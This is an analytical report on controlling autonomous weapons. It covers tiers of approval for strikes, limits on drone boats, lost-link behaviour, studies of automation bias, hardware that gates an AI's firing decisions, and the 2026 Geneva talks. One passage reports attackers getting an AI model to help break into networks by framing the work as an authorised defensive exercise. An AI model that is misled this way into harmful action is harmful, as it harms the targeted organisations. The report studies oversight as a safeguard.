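**Cyber operations in a crisis.** These operations should require higher approval than sinking a boat, even when their effects are reversible. A rival whose air-defence screens go blank may expect bombers next, and the network may also serve its nuclear forces. The drawback is that a fairly mild option becomes harder to use than a violent one. National leaders could reduce the approval delay by authorising one specific operation in advance, such as disrupting a single coastal radar for an hour.

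**Sinking uncrewed boats in open war.** Thibeau's argument is strongest here, and many officers would leave this decision to a machine. But a machine using the earlier detector, with its 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would still attack about 90 harmless craft, some of them probably fishing boats. An officer usually has enough time to approve an attack on a whole group of speedboats. If neutral vessels have left and only 900 harmless craft remain, the false alarms fall to nine. The theatre commander could then reasonably ask national leaders to let machines decide within a closed zone.

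In open war, a launcher may drive away before national leaders answer a request to strike it, but it may also carry a nuclear warhead. Leaders should therefore decide beforehand which types of launcher may be attacked and in which areas, and reserve for themselves the decision to strike any launcher that might be nuclear. The theatre commander would approve each strike on the rest and require a pause before the next attack on the same brigade.

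### Who may change the settings

Only the settings for jamming and interception loosen between peacetime and crisis. Because both are defensive and neither is meant to kill anyone, the theatre commander could order the crisis settings and report the change to national leaders. Only national leaders should be able to order the settings for open war, as they do when they declare a force hostile. Any commander may tighten the settings for their own units.

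No software should be able to change the phase, even if it detects an attack. Otherwise one false alarm could loosen every other limit at once. Different areas can be in different phases, so fighting in the strait need not put ships 500 kilometres away on a war footing.

Permissions should also expire unless someone renews them. In January 1815, British and American troops fought a major battle at New Orleans because they did not know that their governments had signed a peace treaty two weeks earlier. An underwater drone with wartime permissions that last a month could likewise attack after a ceasefire.

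Commanders also have to write the standing orders behind each "machine" cell. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to state what doctors may do if the patient can no longer decide. The directive would cover the system's capabilities and weaknesses, its permitted operating conditions, its authorised missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. Before signing, commanders would rehearse in simulation, slowing down fast events such as cyber defence and speeding up slow ones such as a long undersea patrol. The officer who signs would need to know the system intimately, while more senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.

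The comparison with medicine is limited because a rival, unlike an illness, can study the directive and look for gaps in it. If it learned the 3-kilometre rule, it could hold its drones at 3.1 kilometres. Commanders would have to revise the directives often and keep the exact numbers secret, even if they want the rival to understand the general policy.

### If the theatre headquarters is cut off

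Doctrine has to name successors before an attack. The theatre commander's decisions could pass to a deputy at a second site, and then to the senior component commander. According to the Mitchell Institute (2023), a US air-power think tank, air headquarters tend to keep control of a campaign because their subordinates lack the authority, systems or people to take over. In 2019 and 2020, however, the American air command for the Middle East delegated this work to a headquarters in Afghanistan that had the authority and the means. A successor elsewhere might inherit a theatre commander's powers but see only the part of the crisis visible from one ship.

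Decisions reserved for national leaders should not pass to anyone in the theatre. This fits American doctrine on mission command. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 1-1, Mission Command* calls for training airmen to carry out missions when isolated from higher decision-makers. But Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023) quotes the service as saying that mission command gives subordinates no power to act outside their commander's legal authorities. Submarine captains have routinely exercised mission command almost since navies first used submarines, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, because water blocks communication and transmitting can reveal the submarine's position.

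In the *Marine Corps Gazette*, Valentine (2025) imagines a harder case, in which an American captain is holding a small Japanese island with anti-ship missiles and anti-aircraft batteries. He lost contact with headquarters two days ago, and a fishing trawler offshore is transmitting signals that interfere with his communications. Under the table's rules, he could not sink the trawler in a crisis unless it was about to attack, because people are probably aboard. He could move his force, try another way to report and keep his air defences ready. If isolation gave him more authority, a rival could use a cheap trawler to provoke him into firing first.

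Under this rule, the captain must follow the last phase he was given, so he may let enemy ships pass if war has begun without his knowledge. A theatre commander can reduce this risk by sending couriers or by agreeing on a coded broadcast that announces a change of phase. An uncrewed boat has no successor to take command, so once its permissions expire, it should stop using force and follow its lost-link behaviour.

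### Allies on one network

Allied ships can share an aircraft's position within seconds, but one government's permission to fire does not apply to another's forces. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to act on an AI system's target recommendations and cannot fully audit them. The commander and a coalition partner answer to different authorities. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but does not yet define an operational standard for such cases.

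The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026), written for the US Air Force, recommends sharing information closely across the force while distributing decision authority among subordinate commanders. Allies could likewise share tracks freely while each country applies its own table. Every track should carry a note of who identified it and how. An Australian captain would then treat an American computer's "hostile" label as evidence, but would still need Australian permission to fire. The notes would also make it easier to find the source of a false track, which close sharing can spread to every ship.

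If one allied navy allows automatic interception in a crisis and another requires a person to approve it, the first navy's ship should guard the side from which missiles are most likely to come. For attacks that may kill, allies may be tempted to pass the target to whichever of them has the loosest rules. They could prevent this by agreeing to apply the strictest rule among the countries supplying the sensors and the weapon. This would let one cautious government hold up an attack, so it suits a crisis better than a war for survival.

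### What published doctrine covers

No published doctrine appears to divide decisions by type of response and phase of conflict across all domains, though secret war plans may well be more specific. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) lists separate publications on targeting, electromagnetic spectrum operations and artificial intelligence. American joint doctrine on air defence comes closest, because it separates the authority to identify, prepare and fire, but it covers only aircraft and missiles. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by their autonomy and excludes cyber capabilities. Australia's system of control, which Devitt summarises, covers a weapon from design through testing to deployment and targeting, but does not distinguish between peacetime and crisis.

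Some proposals would widen the existing rules. The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and is also meant to address target selection. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Either step would bring headquarters software under closer review, but a theatre staff would still have to decide who approves the software's recommendations in a crisis.

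### Does reserving decisions lose battles?

The main objection to requiring human approval is that a force that waits for it will lose to one that doesn't. When Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Shanahan (2025) argues that the United States must work on autonomous weapons as urgently as China and Russia do. An article in War on the Rocks raises a separate concern, calling autonomous weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

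Delay does more harm in some decisions than in others. Suppose it takes ten minutes to reach the theatre commander and an hour to reach national leaders. If a ship had to ask the commander for permission to intercept a missile, it would be hit more than eight minutes before the answer came. An hour matters much less for a cyber operation that specialists have spent months preparing, or for deciding whether to fire first on a ship that has been shadowing the fleet for a week. In the table, machines make the decisions where seconds count, and people have time to consider the others.

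People can make some of the decisions in between faster by deciding in advance or by approving several targets at once. National leaders can clear types of launcher before a war, and an officer can approve an attack on 20 boats with one order. Both methods keep a person's judgement in the decision.

The objection does hold for uncrewed forces that lose contact during a war. If only a person may choose their targets, the rival can jam armed boats to stop them from attacking anything new, and may sink them while they wait. National leaders can accept those losses, let the boats choose targets inside a closed zone, or keep crewed ships near enough to restore the link. A navy that expects to be jammed for days should also put fewer of its missiles on boats that cannot fire them without a signal.

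## What limits can be set on an autonomous response, and would they hold in combat?

A standing order can restrain a machine only through conditions that its software can check, such as position, time, type of target or number of shots. An enemy can interfere with most of these checks, so a limit that works in a trial may fail against jammers and decoys.

### Where, when and at what a boat may fire

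Limits on area and time keep a mistake local. In the earlier example, a boat may use force only within two miles of a buoy and until six in the morning. The time limit is more dependable, because a clock aboard needs no outside signal. The area limit depends on the boat's estimate of its own position, which spoofing can falsify. Inertial navigation, which works out a position from motion sensors, needs no satellites, but its errors accumulate. If they grow by up to a mile an hour, a boat that loses its satellite signal at the buoy could be outside the zone after two hours, and should then stop using force. The area limit must also cover the target's position, since a boat inside the zone may carry a missile that flies well beyond it. An attacker can exploit both limits by waiting just outside the zone or until the permission expires.

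Commanders can restrict targets with a list of permitted classes, a list of forbidden ones, or both. The lists differ most when the software cannot classify a target. A drone boat allowed to attack only "uncrewed surface craft" would leave an unknown vessel alone, while one allowed to attack anything except fishing boats and coastguard ships may fire on it. A permitted list is therefore safer in a crisis, though it may let a new type of attack boat through. Adding a forbidden list helps protect targets whose loss would matter out of all proportion to their military value, such as coastguard ships. A rival could exploit the forbidden list by mounting missiles on coastguard ships, or the permitted list by putting one sailor aboard each of its drone boats.

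Neither list helps when the software puts a vessel in the wrong class with high confidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon system that recognises objects in images. Maven was trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until the Pentagon added satellite images of that country.

Checking against a different kind of source can catch some of these errors. A July 2026 House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes another safeguard, warning software that searches for civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and pauses an engagement when it finds a risk.

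A bar on cross-domain responses stops a machine from answering an act in one domain with an act in another unless a person orders it. Staff can write this rule as a short list of threats and allowed responses, such as an interceptor against a missile or a narrow jamming beam against an approaching drone. If a shore station jams the patrol boat, the boat may change frequency or leave, but it may not pass the station's position to a missile battery that fires by itself. This limit should hold well in combat if engineers never build the automatic connection, since an enemy would have nothing to trigger. But the boat may have no useful reply to the jamming, which can continue until someone with authority responds.

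### Caps, pauses and recall

A cap on the size of each response limits the escalation in the earlier model, in which two sides that each answer with 20 per cent more force go from one missile to salvoes of about 1,470 in ten minutes. Suppose one navy limits its automatic salvoes to five missiles and the rival sets no limit. The rival never has more than five missiles to answer, so its salvoes level off at six (5 × 1.2). If the first navy also requires a person to approve any missiles beyond a total of 20, its automatic fire ends at three minutes.

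| Time | Salvo with no cap | Cap of 5 per salvo | Cap of 5 per salvo and 20 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 minutes | 8.9 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 5 minutes | 38 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 1,470 | 5 | 0 |

A cap on the shots in each salvo stops the exchange from growing, but only a cap on total shots ends it. A navy can achieve both without its rival's agreement if the rival's systems are only reacting. If the rival has decided to attack, the caps only leave the navy with fewer shots.

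A limit on total shots has to cover the whole group. Forty boats that are each allowed to fire five missiles can fire 200 between them, and jamming may prevent them from keeping a shared count. The commander can divide the total before they sail, for example by giving four boats five missiles each and sending the others unarmed. An enemy could also use up the total with cheap decoys, so shots at incoming missiles should not count towards it. A cap on the rate of fire gives people more time to step in, but enough attackers arriving at once can overwhelm the boat.

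An automatic pause stops a system after a set number of engagements until a person has looked at the results. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a broader version, modelled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. It would suspend or reduce offensive action when a measure of escalation, such as a count of combatants, fronts and types of weapon, rose too quickly. Sensors would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening. The center acknowledges that an aggressor might gain by staying below the threshold. Missile defence should be exempt, since the other side may not pause.

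Ending a pause can be dangerous too. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer later ordered launchers back to ready status to prepare, but the order automatically triggered an engagement and the missiles hit another friendly aircraft. A system coming out of a pause should discard its old target identifications and make new ones.

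Recall lets a commander end a mission early, for example after a ceasefire, but it cannot bring back a shell that has already been fired. It needs a working link and codes that an enemy cannot copy, since a forged recall could withdraw every boat from the strait. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill on Senator Mark Kelly's website, would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control of jammed or spoofed systems, but only "when appropriate given system design". No design can carry an order through a completely blocked channel, so every boat also needs instructions for what to do when it loses contact.

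### What a boat should do when its link drops

Designers usually choose among four lost-link behaviours, and a rival who knows the choice can exploit any of them.

| Behaviour | Advantage | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Saves the boat and takes it out of the dispute | Jam the strait to clear it without firing, or follow the boats home |
| Loiter near the last position | Allows time to restore the link | Surround and seize the boat, or wait for its fuel to run out |
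| Continue the mission | Makes jamming less useful to the enemy | Cut off the operator just before a doubtful attack, then blame the boat's owner |
| Self-destruct | Keeps software and codes out of enemy hands | Destroy boats with a jammer alone |

Continuing a mission without communications is technically feasible. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating digital operations, describes trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, at times with communications off and satellite positioning unavailable. In a crisis, however, continuing is the riskiest choice for an armed boat. A third party that wanted a war could jam both navies' communications and let their boats meet with nobody able to intervene. Self-destruction is not much safer, because the blast could kill people trying to seize the boat or look like an attack.

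The choice is easier if commanders set separate rules for movement and weapons. In a crisis, a boat without a link could hold fire and sail home. In open war, it could finish an attack on a target that a person had already chosen, inside a closed zone, and then leave. An unarmed survey drone could carry on if its route stayed away from the rival's waters.

A fixed default also lets a rival succeed with brief jamming. If every boat turns for home after ten minutes of silence, ten minutes of jamming clears the strait. If each boat waits for a random period between ten minutes and six hours, the rival may have to transmit for hours, which gives receivers time to locate the jammer. Commanders should not randomise the decision to fire, because they need to know beforehand what they have authorised.

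### Enforcing authority outside the AI model

A written limit is of little use if the software can ignore it or an enemy can trick the software into misreading it. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that attackers had used its model to break into computer networks by presenting the work to it as an authorised defensive exercise, in a campaign that targeted about 30 organisations. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, concluded from this case that a system's own safeguards cannot be the last barrier. He proposed that a separate mechanism, ideally anchored in hardware that the AI does not control, should allow or block actions.

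On the patrol boat, this could be a small computer that controls the gun's firing circuit. When the AI model proposes to fire at a contact, the computer checks the time, the boat's position, the number of shots already fired and the class of the target. If the action is serious enough to need a person's approval, the computer holds the shot for a fixed period, waits for a valid code, and aborts if none arrives. Oktenli would let systems gather more data or change position on their own, but would require human authorisation for a strike that risks irreversible harm. He would also have the system refer more decisions to people when its data become less trustworthy.

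The arrangement would enforce some limits much better than others. The small computer can count shots and read a clock without relying on the AI. But if it takes the target's class from the AI, and the AI has labelled a coastguard ship as an uncrewed boat, it will approve the shot. To catch such errors, the computer needs a separate sensor, or at least a simple check such as the vessel's length. An enemy could also feed the boat contradictory data to keep it waiting for a person. Aborting by default avoids a wrongful attack but may lose the boat, a loss that is usually acceptable in a crisis but much less so in a war. Oktenli describes what such a mechanism should do but does not report a test of one.

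### Five seconds for a human decision

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and defences that must act without any delay would be exempt. According to the group, people cannot understand a situation even at a basic level in less than about three seconds, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. The group regards five seconds as a minimum that makes judgement possible but does not guarantee it.

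The delay would matter little in most encounters at sea. A speedboat doing 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds. A missile at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, which is why the rule exempts urgent defence. The rule would also require commanders to justify removing people from a decision, whereas at present nobody has to justify how little time a person gets to decide.

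Yet five seconds may be too short to achieve much. The same paper maintains that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which suggests the minimum should be longer. If 20 boats recommend a shot at once, an operator with five seconds to review them all has a quarter of a second for each. The effect also depends on what happens if the operator doesn't respond in time. A system that then fires gives the operator only a brief veto, while one that holds fire requires a person's approval, which is what the group asked for in its letter to the two armed services committees in Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026). If jamming cuts a boat off from its operator, the operator can't use the delay at all.

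Another objection is that the important decisions come before the operator's final approval. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who authorises attacks on enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, within fixed boundaries, with set confidence thresholds and abort procedures. It questions whether a click in the last second would add any real judgement, especially from an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire. If the commander has set those limits well, the click may not add much. But an officer with enough time to look at the screen could still notice a coastguard flag and stop an attack that might start a war.

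A dispute about Gaza shows how hard it is to judge human supervision by the time it takes. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites reports that Israeli staff approved some AI-assisted targets in as little as 20 seconds. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. If so, a stricter confidence threshold would have done more than a minimum review time, which would not have addressed the main problem.

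### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The best experimental evidence is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China and Russia, across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

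In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge become overconfident in the technology, while those who learn more come to understand its limits. Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who got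 every practice round right followed AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was sometimes correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. It is therefore easier to tell from the results who relies on a machine than who relies on it too much. The figure for people who knew the most about AI is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

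Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see the correct answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimated that cadets followed its advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

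Training may explain the gap, as the researchers suggest, but they could not prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly during practice against 52 per cent for the other group, although the analysis adjusted for this. Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer.

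The result is moderately encouraging for a theatre commander. If the cadets' rate held at sea, a person in the loop would stop about 92 of every 100 mistaken recommendations. But the cadets were not under fire, and they could see the evidence for themselves, whereas an officer looking at a radar symbol often cannot. The experiment also measured only whether people followed bad advice. It could not test whether they would act when a system failed to warn them, the kind of error to which a person on the loop is most vulnerable.

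### How many machines can one person supervise?

Estimates of how many machines one person can supervise range from four to more than a hundred. Brinkmann reports in *Aerospace America* that tests at NASA's Langley centre suggested more than four aircraft would be problematic, though the result may not apply to every kind of drone operation. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations. In a DARPA programme, however, one person supervised 100 air and ground robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a field experiment in the same programme testing whether a single operator could command more than 150.

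*GURU* notes that the supervisor of the 100 robots repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. IEEE Spectrum reports that overload accounted for 3 per cent of workload estimates. It usually came when the supervisor had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were ready to launch. Julie Adams, who studied the trials, concluded that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought. Three per cent of a four-hour watch is about seven minutes, which in a crisis would probably come just as a clash began and plans had to change.

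An operator's workload depends more on the task than on the number of machines. Moving a swarm to a new street takes one order, but judging whether to fire takes attention for each target. If 100 boats each needed one decision every ten minutes, the operator would have six seconds per decision and no time for anything else. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, favours having one operator authorise engagements for many platforms, with software that flags when a person needs to step in. The operator then depends on the software to detect its own problems. A safer rule would limit the number of armed boats per operator according to how many decisions are expected in the busiest minute, and allow many more unarmed boats.

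### Whether to tell the rival

Publishing a limit can reassure a rival or show it what it can do without punishment. If the rival knows that no uncrewed boat will fire at a coastguard ship, its captains have less reason to shoot first when a boat approaches. They also know that they can use a coastguard ship to seize the boat. If the limit is secret, they can't be sure the boat will hold its fire, but they may then assume it will attack and shoot first.

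A useful test for whether to publish a limit is what a rival would do with the information. If he learns that boats may fire on armed drones that come within 500 metres, his easiest response is to keep his drones further away, which is what the navy wants. If he learns that the boats pause after three engagements, he can send three decoys and attack during the pause. Commanders should therefore consider publishing the limits that a rival can respect by keeping his distance, and concealing those that he can use up or wait out, such as totals, pauses and lost-link delays.

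A government can also explain that limits on its machines do not apply to its human decision-makers. It might announce that its boats will never fire to prevent their own seizure, but that its leaders will decide how to respond if one is seized. The government would thus disclose how the boats will behave but not how it would punish a seizure. The rival may not believe the announcement, because he cannot inspect the code and an update could change it overnight. He will probably learn more from how the boats behave over many encounters, which is another reason to keep their behaviour consistent in the ways that reassure him.

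### A response that nobody can stop

A government might also disclose that its machines will retaliate automatically, much as players in RAND's wargame used their systems' autonomy to show resolve. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that giving up the freedom to back down can strengthen a threat. If a machine will strike back whatever the leaders want, a rival cannot count on their reluctance to go to war over an uncrewed boat. An automatic response that is kept secret is just as dangerous but cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

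The threat also works only if the rival can avoid setting it off. If a faulty trigger causes a strike on a rival who has done nothing, he has no reason to go on showing restraint. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a tense month that the rival will attack a boat, and that the threat of an automatic missile strike on his base cuts this to 1 per cent. The software checks 10,000 harmless contacts that month and, on average, mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack. The threat then lowers the risk of an attack on the boat by four percentage points but creates a risk of about 9.5 per cent of at least one unprovoked strike on the rival.

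To break even, the software could make no more than about one such mistake in 245,000 contacts. Even this limit is too lenient, because it counts an unprovoked strike on a base as no worse than the loss of a boat, when the strike would be far more likely to start a war. Leaders also could not call off the strike if they spotted the mistake in time, because the threat depends on their being unable to.

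An automatic response is much safer if a mistake does little harm. If someone boarded the patrol boat, it could lock its controls, erase its codes and send video of the boarders to headquarters. A rival who expected this would have less reason to seize the boat, because it would gain less and find the seizure harder to deny. If the boarders turned out to be fishermen whose own boat was sinking, the navy would lose some codes but the response would not have killed anyone.

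## What could rival states agree to reduce the risk?

A navy can limit its own boats' fire, but setting rules for a rival's software requires some form of agreement between the two governments. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin made the classic case that enemies can reach one. Their definition of arms control included any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. Two states that disagree about who owns a strait may still both want to avoid a war over a software fault. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) credits Schelling with the related point that war is not zero-sum, so some outcomes are better for both sides.

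Schelling and Halperin thought rivals could cooperate without a treaty, either through a tacit understanding or by each holding back for as long as the other did. They also thought arms control need not mean fewer weapons, since some forces make both sides less afraid of a surprise attack.

### What makes a limit last

Both sides have to be able to see where a limit lies. Schelling's best-known example was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use on the battlefield. Everyone could recognise "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have led to arguments about how much, where and against whom. A rule that keeps armed uncrewed boats three miles from an agreed line is similarly clear, while one that requires "appropriate human judgment" is much more open to argument.

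Agreements also last only if both sides keep benefiting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their missile defences, partly because each expected that a race to build them would leave it no safer. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after its leaders concluded that defences against smaller missile forces were worth more than the limit.

Finally, each side needs some way to check on the other. A government tempted to cheat can weigh what it would gain if undetected against what it would lose if caught. Suppose it would gain 10 or lose 30. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 25 per cent, so inspectors do not have to catch every violation. If the gain is only 1, even a 4 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Where checking is weak, rivals therefore do better to agree on rules that neither would gain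 much by breaking.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. An inspector aboard the patrol boat would have nothing comparable to measure, because its gun, cameras and computer are the same whether the software waits for a person's approval or fires by itself. The owner could also show inspectors one version of the program and load another after they left.

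Reading the boat's code would help, but it would also teach a rival how to defeat the boat. Governments are already guarding against such demands. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Turkey's delegate insisted that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Even full access might not be enough. According to Fujimoto and Benz, methods for working out what a neural network has learned are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

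Hardware gives a few clues about whether a person controlled a weapon. Ukrainian investigators inferred from the lack of suitable antennas in the wreckage that nobody had steered certain Russian drones. But an antenna does not prove human control, since a boat with one may still choose its own targets.

States could also agree to a way of checking disputed attacks afterwards. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep sealed records of each engagement, including the operator's order, and publish a digital fingerprint of each record. If another state disputed an attack, the accused state would open its record, and outsiders could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the record since the fingerprint was published. This might settle a dispute about a single engagement within days, but it could not prove that the original record was true, and it would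 come too late to help a captain decide whether to return fire.

The pace of AI development is another obstacle. Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than nuclear weapons did, so it may have moved on by the time negotiators finish a text. They suggest it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, which are meant to prevent misunderstanding without limiting forces.

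### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The main formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus, but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

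The elements begin by describing the weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the description as covering weapons and components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the record that a system's capability matters, whatever its designers built it to do. He also distinguished a weapon sent against a particular formation that staff have identified from one that picks its own targets from a category. American policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in much the same way.

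Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", which left out equipment that only helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing. A post on EJIL: Talk! disputes this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third guide the missile, and their roles can change from hour to hour. A coastal radar, a satellite and a missile battery might together qualify as an autonomous weapon in one engagement but not the next, which would make such weapons even harder for a rival to count.

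Much of the rest concerns human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system could undertake by itself. States would also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, and ensure that people could deactivate it in time or that it could disable itself. A theatre commander might put very similar limits in a standing order.

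The final version was weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The group removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility in how states exercise human judgment.

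### The two-year mandate

The parties then had to decide at a review conference in November what to do with the elements. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of its members.

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. China did not vote against the resolution, but the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel did.

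The convention works by consensus, so the vote could not decide the outcome in Geneva, where one government can block a proposal. The convention's members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed talks on a binding instrument. They wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

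The conference closed early on 21 November after agreeing to less than either proposal called for. A News reports that the experts have two more years to work on an instrument and will recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down".

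Governments had set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria's delegate argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing. China's delegate asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone but did not say what it should contain. Turkey opposed any binding instrument. These positions make a strict treaty by 2028 unlikely, though a non-binding text that the main military powers accept is plausible.

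### How far humanitarian law deals with escalation

A treaty that followed the Geneva elements exactly would still permit many of the acts most likely to widen a conflict. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Once two states are at war, a warship is normally a lawful target, and the law does not require the attacker to consider whether sinking it will bring a third country into the war or make a nuclear-armed state fear for its missiles.

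The December draft would forbid the use of autonomous weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In the law, "effects" means such things as blast, fire and harm to civilians, not a rival government's decision to retaliate. The draft never mentions escalation. Its closest provision is a call for states to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", which covers some accidents but not an intended attack that the rival sees as crossing a threshold.

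The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This is one of the most protective proposals for civilians because it excludes objects that are only temporarily in military use, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. But it would also permit attacks on launchers that may hold nuclear missiles and on radars that warn of nuclear attack, which could escalate a conflict. A theatre commander would need a further list of military targets that autonomous weapons must not attack.

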